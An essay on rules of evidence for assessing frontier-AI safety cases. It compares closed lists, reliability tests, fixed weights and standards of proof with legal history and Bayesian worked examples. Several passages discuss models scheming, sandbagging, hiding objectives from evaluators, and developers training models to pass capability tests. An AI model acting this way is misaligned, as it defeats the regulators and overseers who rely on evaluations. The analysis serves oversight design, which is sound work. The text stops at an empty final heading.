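# Should AI safety cases use fixed categories of admissible evidence or open expert judgment?

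## What a safety case is and what its assessor must decide

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have written safety cases since the 1960s, first for British nuclear plants and later for oil platforms, railways and military equipment. Since about 2024, AI developers, academics and government institutes have been adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The assessor is the person or body, usually a regulator, that decides whether a safety case shows that the system is safe enough.

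An assessor must either accept only the kinds of evidence named in advance or let experts weigh whatever the developer offers. Courts have faced the same choice for centuries and have tried both approaches. Writers on AI safety cases have mostly drawn on engineering, so the comparison with courts goes beyond what they argue, and it holds only as far as the two kinds of decision are alike.

### The parts of the argument

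*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's sketch of a case for a widely available model, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope specifies the model, users, safeguards and time period that the argument covers. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the case makes an allowance for later gains from better tools, prompting and further training. Once the gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

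Claims and arguments connect the evidence to the objective. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack". The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims that, if all true, imply the developer has met it, and explains why the evidence supports each one. Most early AI safety cases use an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This argument no longer works once a model can do dangerous things. The developer then has to show that safeguards will contain the model or that it will not use its dangerous abilities, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues found that methods for producing this evidence were far less settled. An assessor will therefore need different kinds of evidence as models improve, whatever rule it adopts.

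By convention, a system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. If the assessor rejects a piece of evidence, the developer has to fill the resulting gap in the argument. The argument must also address outcomes. Proving that it ran every recommended test shows the developer was diligent, but it still has to explain why the results mean the system is safe.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have borrowed only part of the safety case method from safety engineering. Most AI safety cases rely on tests at the point of release, they say, but a safety case should cover a system from early design to decommissioning. They point out that in aerospace, engineering decisions throughout development make a system safe to deploy, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. If they are right, the evidence should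 include records of how the developer built the model as well as how the finished model behaved. It is uncertain how much safety cases improve safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) favours the method but acknowledges that critics have found no robust evidence that it works as a regulatory approach, and that industries adopt it largely on face validity.

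### Who writes, reviews and decides

The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Buhl and colleagues give the reviewer two jobs. The first is to check whether the smaller claims logically imply the objective. The second is to judge how strongly the evidence supports each claim, which may include rerunning some of the tests. Rules of evidence mainly affect the second job. A regulator sometimes acts as both reviewer and decision-maker, and "assessor" below means someone who does both.

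Practice so far has been looser than the scheme. Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little contact with Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

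METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had more access to the developer when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It saw non-public material and asked staff questions, under an agreement that gave Anthropic a general veto over publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

Neither group of reviewers could refuse permission. In Britain, at least, an assessor with that power is still a proposal. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed independent verification of safety claims, pre-release safety evidence and a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation.

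### The kinds of evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest inventory of what AI safety cases contain, based on a review of 112 studies, and sorts the evidence into seven families.

| Family | What it consists of | What makes it credible |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, user studies and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) | Representative data, repeatable procedures, coverage of the conditions of use |
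| Comparative | Benchmark results set against those of humans or older systems | A fair comparator, equal scope, statistically significant differences |
| Model-based | Risk estimates from probabilistic models or simulations | Open assumptions, calibration against real data, sensitivity analysis |
| Expert-derived | Structured judgement by specialists, scenario exercises, forecasts | Diverse expertise, open reasoning, explicit uncertainty |
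| Formal | Mathematical proofs that a safety property holds | Sound proofs, a close match between the verified model and the real system |
| Operational | Logs, monitoring reports and audit trails from real use | Recent data, authentic records, a clear link to the system version |
| Mechanistic | Interpretability findings, drawn from a model's internal computations and not only from its outputs | Only general criteria, such as independence and reproducibility |

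Lee and colleagues call their seven categories "descriptive and compositional, not mutually exclusive", meaning that one item can belong to several. For example, they list a proof about one part of a system as both formal and mechanistic evidence. Their description leaves open whether some future kind of evidence might fit none of the seven. They were recording what safety-case writers had used up to August 2025, and they do not propose that a regulator should refuse everything else. A regulator could still turn their table into a closed list, where only the kinds of evidence named in it may count. It would then have to decide which category an overlapping item belongs to, which Lee and colleagues did not need to do.

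Some families of evidence are also used far more than others. By the paper's mapping, about forty of the studies explicitly use empirical evidence and six use mechanistic evidence. Mechanistic evidence is also the only family for which the paper gives no separate quality criteria, presumably because so few people have had to judge it.

Some evidence consists of a search that found nothing. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects safety cases to include failed attacks by red teams, but the developer must also argue that the search was reliable, for instance that the attackers were skilled enough and had good reason to try hard.

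### Four exhibits

Suppose a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a new model to the public. The developer claims in its safety case that the model will not cause catastrophic harm, and submits four exhibits.

- Exhibit A is a set of capability evaluations, tests of what the model can do, in which it failed at a range of dangerous tasks.
- Exhibit B is a report by an outside red team that tried to get dangerous help from the model and did not succeed.
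- Exhibit C is an interpretability finding. Researchers examined the model's internal computations and found no hidden objective, meaning no goal that the model pursues while concealing it.
- Exhibit D is a signed opinion from a respected expert that the model is safe enough to release.

May the assessor consider all four, and who decides what each is worth?

Real reviews give some idea of how hard it is to weigh evidence. The nearest case to exhibit A is the set of tests that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett and colleagues asked whether the results were more likely if the company's claim was true than if it was false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a harmless model would fail the dangerous tasks 95 per cent of the time, and a dangerous model that hides its abilities would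 fail them 50 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 1.9, so failure on the tests would less than double the odds that the model is harmless.

The reviewers declined to publish figures of this kind because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped, so they gave their verdicts in words. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They also noted that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

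Exhibit B has much the same weakness as Exhibit A. Evaluators and red teams both observe behaviour, so a model that hides its capabilities might fool both. An assessor who treats the two exhibits as independent would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

Exhibit C might fill the gap because it examines the model's internals. Barrett and colleagues complain that behavioural tests show what a model did on particular tasks, while the safety claim is that the model has no dangerous internal capabilities. Buhl and colleagues likewise expected that safety cases might come to rely on evidence from inside models, though they thought the methods immature. But C is also a search that found nothing, so it is only as strong as the method's ability to detect a hidden objective when one exists. AISI suggests using a red team or other evidence to establish that accuracy. The assessor may therefore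 be unable to decide how much weight to give C without a further exhibit showing how accurate the method is.

The closest counterpart to exhibit D is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic went back to them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

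METR found the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed with its conclusion. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use that had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. An assessor deciding before release could not have had the evidence from public use, but it might well have had its own evaluations. Whoever writes a rule of evidence has to decide whether the assessor may use those evaluations when the developer has not submitted them.

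### Two errors and three aims

An assessor can err by approving an unsafe system or by refusing a safe one. Rules about which evidence is admissible change how likely each error is. If the rules exclude interpretability findings, a mistaken finding cannot lead the assessor to approve a dangerous model, but the assessor may refuse a safe model whose developer had no better evidence. For frontier AI, approving an unsafe system looks much worse than refusing a safe one, since the harm could be catastrophic and a refused developer can usually return with more evidence. But avoiding unsafe approvals cannot be the assessor's only aim, because it could achieve that by refusing every application.

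Besides limiting errors, a rule of evidence should be predictable, hard to game and open to new evidence. These three aims come from Buhl and colleagues' comparison of safety cases with specific rules about how developers must test and build their systems.

Predictability means that a developer can tell beforehand what evidence will count, and that two assessors with the same file would reach the same answer. Specific rules are more predictable than safety cases, because the outcome of a safety case depends on the regulator's judgement.

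Gaming means satisfying the form of an evidence requirement without achieving the safety it is meant to show. Buhl and colleagues do not say whether rules or subjective review resists gaming better. Rules can have loopholes, and a subjective review can let a weak case through. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what the developer had already decided.

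Safety cases are more open to new evidence than rules are. Rules go out of date, are hard to change, and give developers little reason to invent better methods.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that conditions in frontier AI favour safety cases, perhaps with specific rules for the risks that regulators understand best. A regulator that has chosen safety cases must still decide how freely to admit evidence in them, and the same three aims conflict in that decision too.

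Researchers already disagree about how far fixed rules should replace safety-case arguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep replacing safety cases with precise rules as the frontier advances and good practice for older capabilities becomes clear. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal, by other authors, to harden safety-case arguments into fixed standards. They think the method exists to allow arguments that fit the particular system, which fixed standards would prevent. A fixed standard is at least conceivable for exhibit A, where developers have years of practice with the tests, but there is hardly any practice from which to write one for exhibit C.

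## Five things a rule of evidence can fix

A regulator that wrote a fixed standard for exhibit A, the capability evaluations, would have to decide what the standard should fix. It could establish that such tests count as evidence, specify how well the developer must run them, or set how much a good result should raise the assessor's confidence. Lawyers treat these as separate decisions, and five decisions of this kind matter for a safety case.

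| Question | Rule that fixes the answer | A strict version, applied to the four exhibits |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of evidence count? | Closed list | The list omits interpretability findings, so the assessor ignores C |
| How reliable must an item be before the assessor considers it? | Reliability test | C counts only if the developer has measured how often the method misses a hidden objective planted on purpose |
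| How much does each kind weigh? | Legal proof | A clean set of capability evaluations always multiplies the odds of safety by four |
| What is the least a claim needs? | Minimum-evidence rule | No approval without an outside red-team report such as B |
| How sure must the assessor be? | Standard of proof | Approval only if the claim is at least 95 per cent likely to be true |

A regulator can fix any one of these answers and leave the rest open. For example, it could let assessors weigh evidence as they see fit but still hold them to a strict standard of proof. Ambos (2023), in *«Intime conviction» in Germany*, makes this distinction for criminal courts. *Intime conviction*, roughly "inner conviction", is the French name for free evaluation. It describes how a judge gets from the evidence to a belief, but the judge also needs a standard, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", for how firm that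 belief must be.

Legal proof and minimum-evidence rules are also easy to confuse, because both name particular evidence in advance. Full legal proof makes that evidence sufficient, whatever the judge thinks of it. A minimum-evidence rule makes it necessary, but the judge must also be convinced. If an AI regulator used full legal proof, a developer could release any model that passed the named tests, even if the assessor believed the model was dangerous. Under a minimum-evidence rule, a developer that had not submitted the tests could not release its model, but the assessor would never have to approve a model because of its test results. The worst error such a rule can force is a mistaken refusal, so it is much easier to defend where unsafe approvals are the more serious error. In *Evaluation of Evidence* (2019), the legal historian Damaška makes a case for well-chosen minimum-evidence rules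 in modern criminal courts, and expects them to matter more as scientific methods replace judges' intuition on more questions.

A closed list is more like a rule about weight than it first appears. In a jury trial, the judge can keep evidence from the jurors, but at a regulator the same staff usually read the file and decide. Damaška describes the same situation in the old continental courts, where judges often heard convincing testimony from witnesses whom the law disqualified, and then had to give it no value. Modern German criminal trials have a closed list for proving guilt, and Ambos reports a related complaint that judges who can weigh evidence freely may end up considering material from outside the list. An AI regulator that barred interpretability findings would likewise rely on its staff to disregard findings they had already read, unless a separate office screened the file first.

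### How courts combine the rules

Matching the fixed approach to civil law (the code-based tradition of continental Europe) and the open approach to common law (the tradition of England and the United States) is a poor guide to the present. It was roughly right for continental Europe before the nineteenth century, when many of its courts used Roman-canon proof, a form of legal proof, though Damaška argues that even then judges had more discretion than the usual account allows.

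Most civil law courts now weigh evidence freely, and some also place almost no limit on the kinds of evidence they will hear. *Question écrite n° 50093*, Karamanli's written question to the French justice minister, summarises article 427 of the French code of criminal procedure as allowing any kind of evidence to establish an offence unless a statute provides otherwise, with the judge deciding by inner conviction. Other codes combine free weighing with a closed list of admissible kinds of evidence. According to Duijkersloot, de Vries and Widdershoven in *The Netherlands*, a Dutch criminal court may convict only on five listed kinds of evidence, may not convict on anonymous statements alone, and must also be convinced of guilt. By contrast, Dutch administrative courts reviewing a fine, which is also a punishment under Dutch law, may accept any material that helps to prove the facts.

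Judges in common law courts keep out much relevant evidence, such as many second-hand statements. Since the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, American federal judges have also tested the reliability of expert methods. Roger Park, reviewing an earlier book by Damaška, describes Anglo-American evidence law as rejecting free proof in favour of "a grotesque jumble of technicalities". Once evidence is admitted, however, the jury mostly decides how much weight to give it.

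German civil procedure fixes some of these five things and leaves others mostly open. The European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence* lists five sources of formal proof: inspection by the court, witnesses, experts, documents and questioning of the parties. Judges weigh all of them freely, except for a few items whose value the code fixes, such as the record of the court's own proceedings. The law requires a minimum of evidence only in special cases, such as committing someone to an institution, which requires an expert opinion. The standard of proof is high, since the judge must reach a practical certainty that silences doubt without excluding it entirely.

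For interim relief, where the court makes a temporary order, the standard of proof drops to "more likely than not" and the closed list no longer applies, so the parties may submit sworn statements. This combination would suit an AI regulator that issued provisional permits, because a mistake based on incomplete evidence matters less when the regulator can soon reverse it. But the regulator may not be able to reverse a release, particularly of a model whose weights anyone can download.

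German civil procedure mostly lacks a reliability test. A court can refuse evidence that is unsuitable for proving the point, but it rarely does, because it may not judge evidence before taking it. The rules are stricter about who chose the expert. A report that one side commissioned counts as expert evidence only in exceptional cases, and only if both sides agree. Exhibit D, the signed opinion that the developer submits, would probably not qualify, however distinguished its author.

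### The four exhibits in numbers

The effect of each rule is easier to see with figures. An assessor can combine evidence with the formula

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratios

The prior odds are the odds that the safety claim is true before the assessor looks at the exhibits, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each exhibit multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Multiplying their separate ratios is correct only if the exhibits are independent, meaning that once the assessor knows whether the model is safe, the result of one exhibit doesn't help predict the result of another.

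As an illustration, suppose the prior odds are even, the exhibits are independent, and the likelihood ratios are 4 for the capability evaluations (A), 3 for the red-team report (B) and 5 for the interpretability finding (C). The assessor leaves out the expert's opinion (D) because it probably rests on the other three, and including it would count them twice. The posterior odds are then 4 × 3 × 5, or 60 to 1, a probability of 98.4 per cent. If the standard of proof is 95 per cent, the assessor approves the model.

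Suppose a closed list bars exhibit C. The odds fall to 12 to 1, a probability of 92.3 per cent, and the assessor refuses approval. If 5 was the right ratio for C, the developer has lost an approval that the evidence justified because of the list.

But C may be much weaker evidence. If the method usually finds nothing even in models that do have hidden objectives, the true ratio might be only 1.2. The odds are then 14.4 to 1, or 93.5 per cent, and the assessor should refuse. An assessor who believed the ratio was 5 would calculate 98.4 per cent and approve. The closed list would have prevented this mistake even if nobody at the regulator knew how good the method was.

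In this example the assessor only needs to know whether C's ratio is at least about 1.6, because the 95 per cent standard corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 and A and B have already brought the odds to 12 to 1. Whether the ratio is 3 or 5 would make no difference to the decision. A regulator that wanted a reliability test for exhibits like C could ask for enough trials on models with planted objectives to show that the ratio is comfortably above the level needed.

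Other assumptions matter as much as C. A and B overlap, because both observe only behaviour. If B adds nothing once the assessor has seen A, the odds with C drop to 20 to 1, or 95.2 per cent, which only just passes. An assessor who began with odds of 4 to 1 against the claim would end at 15 to 1 in favour, or 93.8 per cent, and refuse. None of the five rules fixes these prior odds. The convention that a system is unsafe by default determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient, but not how likely the claim was at the start. Two assessors who started from different odds could therefore follow the same closed list and standard of proof, agree about every exhibit, and still disagree about the model.

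The standard of proof depends on how bad each error is. If wrongly approving a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing a safe one, the assessor should approve only when the probability that the model is safe exceeds 95 per cent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent, and the three exhibits together fall well short. For catastrophic risks, 1,000 seems closer to the true ratio and is, if anything, too low, so 95 per cent is a convenient figure for the arithmetic, not a recommendation.

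Few decision-makers work this way. According to Ambos, attempts to define the German standard of proof mathematically never found much support, partly because a calculation cannot replace reasons that other people can examine. But an assessor who reasons in words, as Barrett and colleagues did, can still overrate C or count A and B twice, and the mistake is harder to find.

### Why more evidence should help

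The example might seem to favour the closed list, since it protected the regulator from a bad exhibit. A well-known argument against such lists comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. By that argument, a rule that makes an assessor ignore C can only do harm, at least if the assessor resembles that reasoner.

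Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957 about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. One probability that Eclipse will win is based only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another is based on that fact and many others. Ayer asked why we should prefer to bet on the second if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Good's answer and its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had made a closely related argument in 1931.

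Good's reasoner has a set of possible acts, a probability for each hypothesis, and a utility (a number for how good the outcome is) for each act under each hypothesis. The reasoner always picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. The reasoner can run a free experiment and knows how probable each result is under each hypothesis. After seeing the result, the reasoner updates the probabilities and then chooses an act.

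The present example can illustrate the proof, which is short. Suppose exhibits A and B have brought the odds that a model is safe to 12 to 1, so that 1,300 applications include 1,200 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. Wrongly refusing a safe model is a loss of 1 unit, and wrongly approving an unsafe one is a loss of 19. Suppose also that exhibit C comes back clean for 95 per cent of the safe models and 19 per cent of the unsafe ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 5.

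| Result of C | Models | Cost of approving them all | Cost of refusing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,140 safe, 19 unsafe | 361 | 1,140 |
| Not clean | 60 safe, 81 unsafe | 1,539 | 60 |
| Total | 1,200 safe, 100 unsafe | 1,900 | 1,200 |

An assessor who ignores C has to treat all 1,300 applications alike. Refusing them all gives the smaller of the two column totals, a loss of 1,200. An assessor who looks at C can approve the clean models and refuse the others, for a loss of 361 + 60, or 421. Choosing the act with the smaller loss in each row can never do worse than choosing one act for every row, because the assessor can always make the same choice in both rows.

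Good's proof is the general version of that remark, stated for utilities instead of costs. Write f(j,k) for the utility of act j if the experiment gives result k, weighted by how probable that result is under each hypothesis and by how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

The left side is the expected utility of looking at the evidence and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without looking. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever the result, in which case the evidence could not have changed the decision.

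Good's proof justified collecting new evidence, whereas Ayer's puzzle was about using evidence one already has, as an assessor with the developer's file does. Good argued that consulting a record is itself an observation, so the proof also applies to existing evidence as long as reading the record takes practically no resources.

### When the conditions fail

**Cost.** Assessors have to read evidence and may have to rerun the tests. In the table, looking at C saves 779 units over 1,300 applications, or about 0.6 of a unit each. If checking an interpretability finding costs more than that, the regulator would do better not to read it. If checking cost nothing, the regulator would have no natural point at which to stop looking at evidence. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a version of Good's result for buyers who can inspect information before paying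 for it, and notes that they would want to inspect more and more if inspection were free.

A closed list addresses this problem by limiting what the assessor has to study and what expertise the regulator has to hire. Even Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who attacked rules of evidence most fiercely, accepted some exclusions on these grounds. *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding* (Lee, 2025) recounts that he wanted courts to admit all relevant evidence unless doing so would cause a greater injustice, such as excessive delay or expense. For a frontier model, though, cost looks like a weak reason to bar a whole kind of evidence. A few months of specialists' time costs little compared with a catastrophe, and a regulator could charge the developer for it.

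**Correct weighing.** Good's reasoner knows how probable each result is under each hypothesis, but hardly anyone knows this for exhibit C. Suppose C comes back clean for 79 per cent of unsafe models, not 19 per cent, so that its true ratio is about 1.2. An assessor who still believes the ratio is 5 approves every model with a clean result, including 79 unsafe ones, for a loss of 1,501. Refusing the safe models whose results were not clean adds 60, for a total of 1,561. Ignoring C would have led to a loss of 1,200. An assessor who knew the true ratio would have refused every application, with the same loss of 1,200, so C does harm only when someone overrates it.

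Good's theorem still holds under some less ideal conditions. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), extends it to uncertain evidence, such as a log that an assessor is only fairly sure is genuine. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2015), show that it does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories currently available. For example, an assessor who can say only that C's ratio lies between 1.2 and 5 has a posterior probability anywhere from 93.5 to 98.4 per cent, a range that straddles the standard. Most assessors of interpretability findings probably have imprecise beliefs of this kind today.

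Lee argues that free proof overlooks such limits, and that unregulated reasoning often amplifies bias instead of correcting it. A reliability test addresses the problem most directly, because it requires the developer to show how often the method misses planted objectives. If it misses 79 in 100, the evidence is inadmissible. The assessor still has to judge whether planted objectives resemble real ones, so the test shifts some of the difficulty to that judgment. Legal proof would give every clean interpretability finding the same modest ratio, say 1.5. That leads to a refusal at 94.7 per cent, which is right if the true ratio is 1.2 and wrong if it is 5.

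*Against "Free Proof"* takes a middle position for courts. It argues that the law should regulate when judges exclude evidence, prefer one item to another, or require corroboration, rather than leave the weight of evidence to their preferences. German appeal courts are less strict. They let the trial judge weigh the evidence but, as Ambos describes, require written reasons that an outsider could find convincing, and their decisions have gradually built up unwritten rules of evaluation. An AI regulator could do the same, although it would need to make many decisions before such rules emerged.

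**Selective evidence.** A developer decides what goes into its safety case, whereas the reasoner in Good's setting sees whatever result the experiment gives. Suppose the red team did extract dangerous help from the model, so that B's true ratio is 0.1. All three exhibits together would give odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If the developer leaves B out, A and C give 20 to 1, or 95.2 per cent, and the model passes.

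Repetition has a similar effect. If 80 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones pass a test, a pass has a ratio of 4. But a developer that runs five independent versions of the test and submits one pass can do so for nearly every safe model and 67 per cent of dangerous ones, so the ratio for a submitted pass is only about 1.5. Anthropic's survey, which METR reviewed, had a mild form of this problem because the company followed up only with staff whose first answers counted against its claim.

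An ideal reasoner would allow for all this, treating the missing red-team report as a bad sign and asking how many tests the developer had run. With the right ratios for what the developer chose to show, Good's theorem would hold again. But a real assessor may not know what is missing. A minimum-evidence rule helps because it takes part of the choice away from the developer. If approval requires an outside red team's report, a developer who leaves out B is refused. To deal with repeated testing as well, the rule would have to require the results of every run of a named test.

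Another remedy is for the court to gather its own evidence. A German criminal court must investigate the relevant facts itself, and Ambos notes that the judge may evaluate the evidence only once it is complete. In German civil cases the parties choose what to put forward, but each has an opponent with a reason to supply what the other left out. A developer applying to a regulator normally has no opponent, so an assessor who relies on the submitted file has neither an independent investigation nor an opposing party to fill the gaps. That is a strong reason to let assessors use their own evaluations, even ones the developer would rather leave out.

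Raising the standard of proof is a poor substitute for these rules. If a regulator raised it to 99 per cent, the assessor who wrongly gave C a ratio of 5 would have refused the model, because 98.4 per cent would no longer be enough, but the same assessor would also refuse when the ratio really was 5. A higher standard does even less against selection, because a developer that can choose its evidence can keep adding favourable exhibits until the apparent odds are high enough.

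## Weights fixed by law, and why Europe gave them up

Criminal courts in continental Europe relied on legal proof from the thirteenth century until the French Revolution, and some kept parts of it well into the nineteenth. Their system, Roman-canon proof, took its rules from Roman and Church law. For about five hundred years, courts used it alongside the torture of suspects. Historians disagree about how tightly its rules bound judges. The answer matters to an AI regulator because the rule that led to torture may have been a minimum-evidence rule, the kind that otherwise looks safest.

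### Full proofs, half proofs and quarter proofs

In *Conviction According to Conscience*, Fraher (1989) imagines a case that law students in Bologna might have heard in 1275. Seius, who has recently sworn to kill his enemy Titius, slips into Titius's shed. A priest, a merchant and a physician see him go in with his sword drawn, hear a cry, and see him come out with blood on the blade. They find Titius dying. A modern jury would probably convict Seius, but a court that strictly followed the Roman-canon rules could not, because nobody saw the blow.

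Earlier courts could have settled any doubt about Seius by an ordeal, for instance with hot iron, and taken the result as God's judgment. The Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of the Church, banned ordeals in 1215. For crimes that carried death or maiming, the courts then required proof as clear as the midday sun, and the rules defined that standard. *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (Langbein, 1978) describes the scale.

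| Evidence against the accused | Value | What the court could do |
|---|---|---|
| Two unimpeachable eyewitnesses to the crime | Full proof | Sentence the accused to death or maiming |
| A voluntary confession | Full proof | Sentence the accused to death or maiming |
| One eyewitness | Half proof | Order torture |
| A bloody dagger and stolen goods in the suspect's possession | Two quarter proofs, which make a half | Order torture |
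| The dagger alone | Quarter proof | Neither |

Circumstantial evidence ranked low because it required an inference, which depended on what the particular judge found persuasive. Eyewitness testimony seemed to need no inference. Ambos, citing Damaška, notes that this was a mistake, since perception involves some inference too. An assessor can make a similar mistake with capability evaluations by treating a model's failure at a dangerous task as direct evidence of inability, when that conclusion depends on inferring that the model was trying.

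Langbein argues that the jurists made the rules so strict because people who had trusted God to decide would accept human judges only if the law removed their discretion. Fraher disagrees. He points out that church lawyers knew at least half a century before 1215 that the two-witness rule was hard to work with, and that thirteenth-century jurists argued openly for giving judges more latitude. He thinks others defended the strict rules because judges had strong temptations to abuse discretion and little else restrained them. Damaška adds that the Church needed to supervise its lower courts. A superior could check from the file whether two witnesses had testified, but not so easily whether the judge was right to believe them. If Fraher is right, the case for fixed weights depends on how well other controls restrain the decision-maker, and it is weaker for a regulator whose decisions outsiders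 can review.

### How the confession rule led to torture

The two-eyewitness rule worked for crimes committed in the open, and the confession rule worked for criminals who repented. Neither rule let courts convict an unrepentant person who had killed in private. Courts could do little about a shortage of eyewitnesses, but they could force a suspect in custody to confess, and Langbein traces the law of torture to that difference.

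The law regulated torture closely. A magistrate could order it only after establishing a half proof, a requirement meant to limit torture to suspects who were very probably guilty. He could not ask leading questions. He had to press for details that, in the words of a German statute of 1532, "no innocent person can know", and then verify them as far as he could. If the accused said he had buried the dagger under an oak tree, the magistrate was supposed to send someone to dig there. Since only a voluntary confession counted, the accused also had to repeat it a day or so later, without torture. If he withdrew it, the magistrate could torture him again, so suspects soon learned to confirm what they had said.

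Some of these safeguards made sense. An innocent person is unlikely to know where the dagger is, so a confession that leads to it has a high likelihood ratio. But magistrates let details slip in their questions, and some innocent suspects already knew something about the crime. Some courts hardly verified anything, and an unverified confession mainly depended on how much pain the accused could bear.

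Some invented figures show how torture can weaken a confession as evidence. Suppose a half proof puts the odds of guilt at 4 to 1. If 20 per cent of guilty suspects and 0.1 per cent of innocent ones confess freely, a free confession has a likelihood ratio of 200 and raises the odds to 800 to 1. Now suppose torture without verification makes 80 per cent of the guilty and 40 per cent of the innocent confess. The ratio is then 2 and the odds are 8 to 1, so one in nine of those who confess is innocent. The law treated both confessions as full proof, though in the second case most of the evidence of guilt came from the half proof, which was not legally enough to convict.

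Something similar can happen under any rule that makes one kind of evidence decisive. People who need the decision work to produce that evidence, often in ways that make it a less reliable sign of the fact it should prove, while its legal weight stays the same. Economists usually call this Goodhart's law. Suppose a regulator decides that a clean set of capability evaluations always multiplies the odds of safety by four, because in the past 80 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones produced clean results. Developers now have a reason to train their models to do badly on those particular tests. If the rate of clean results rises to 64 per cent for dangerous models and stays at 80 per cent for safe ones, a clean result should multiply the odds by only 1.25, but the assessor still has to multiply by four.

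Langbein compares the European system with American plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor offers leniency in return for a guilty plea. In the 1730s the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, completed 12 to 20 felony jury trials a day. By 1968 the average felony jury trial in Los Angeles took 7.2 days, and in the 1970s guilty pleas accounted for up to 99 per cent of felony convictions in some American jurisdictions. Juries weigh evidence freely, so fixed weights cannot explain this reliance on guilty pleas. In both systems the formal process for convicting someone had become too demanding for everyday use, and a confession allowed courts to avoid it.

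An AI regulator could create the same pressure without fixing any weights. If it required proof that a model has no hidden objective before any method could reliably provide that proof, developers would look for something easier to produce that they could call proof, and a government that wanted the model released might accept it.

### Lesser punishments for lesser proof

Judges also found ways around the rules without a confession. Thomas de Piperata, a thirteenth-century law professor whose work Fraher examines, argued that a judge could convict outright if circumstantial evidence made guilt certain. He also argued that a city's statutes could let its magistrates convict on less than full proof. Many jurists rejected the first argument, but mainstream jurists accepted the second, so whether Seius was convicted might have depended on the city where he was caught.

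*Taking the Evolution of the Standards of Proof for a Criminal Conviction Seriously* (Della Torre, 2025) describes a compromise that spread more widely. Courts came to convict on very strong circumstantial evidence but imposed a penalty milder than death, which the judge chose. Jurists called this penalty an extraordinary punishment. According to Damaška, courts also passed judgments between conviction and acquittal, which left suspects under heavy restrictions and allowed the prosecution to resume if full proof turned up.

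By the seventeenth century some rulers were no longer satisfied with milder penalties. Naples in 1621, the Papal States in 1743 and Tuscany in 1744 let judges impose death on circumstantial evidence, at least for some crimes. The papal order required evidence that removed "any reasonable hesitation" from the judge's mind. It came 27 years before the Boston Massacre trial, which historians usually cite as the first documented use of "reasonable doubt" in an Anglo-American court. Each judge had to decide for himself whether circumstantial evidence was strong enough, so personal conviction was replacing the fixed scale well before the French Revolution.

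Della Torre considers this a failure by the system's own standards, because rules meant to limit the judges' power gave them power over the sentence as well. Extraordinary punishment was also an odd way to deal with doubt, since Seius either killed Titius or did not, and he doesn't deserve half a punishment in either case.

A limited permit for an AI model makes more sense, because restricting the release reduces the harm if the assessor is wrong. The 95 per cent standard assumed that a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If limiting the release to a few hundred vetted users cuts that ratio to 4, then 80 per cent is enough. Exhibits A and B alone would meet that standard, so the developer could have the limited permit without the disputed interpretability finding.

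### What the rules forced judges to do

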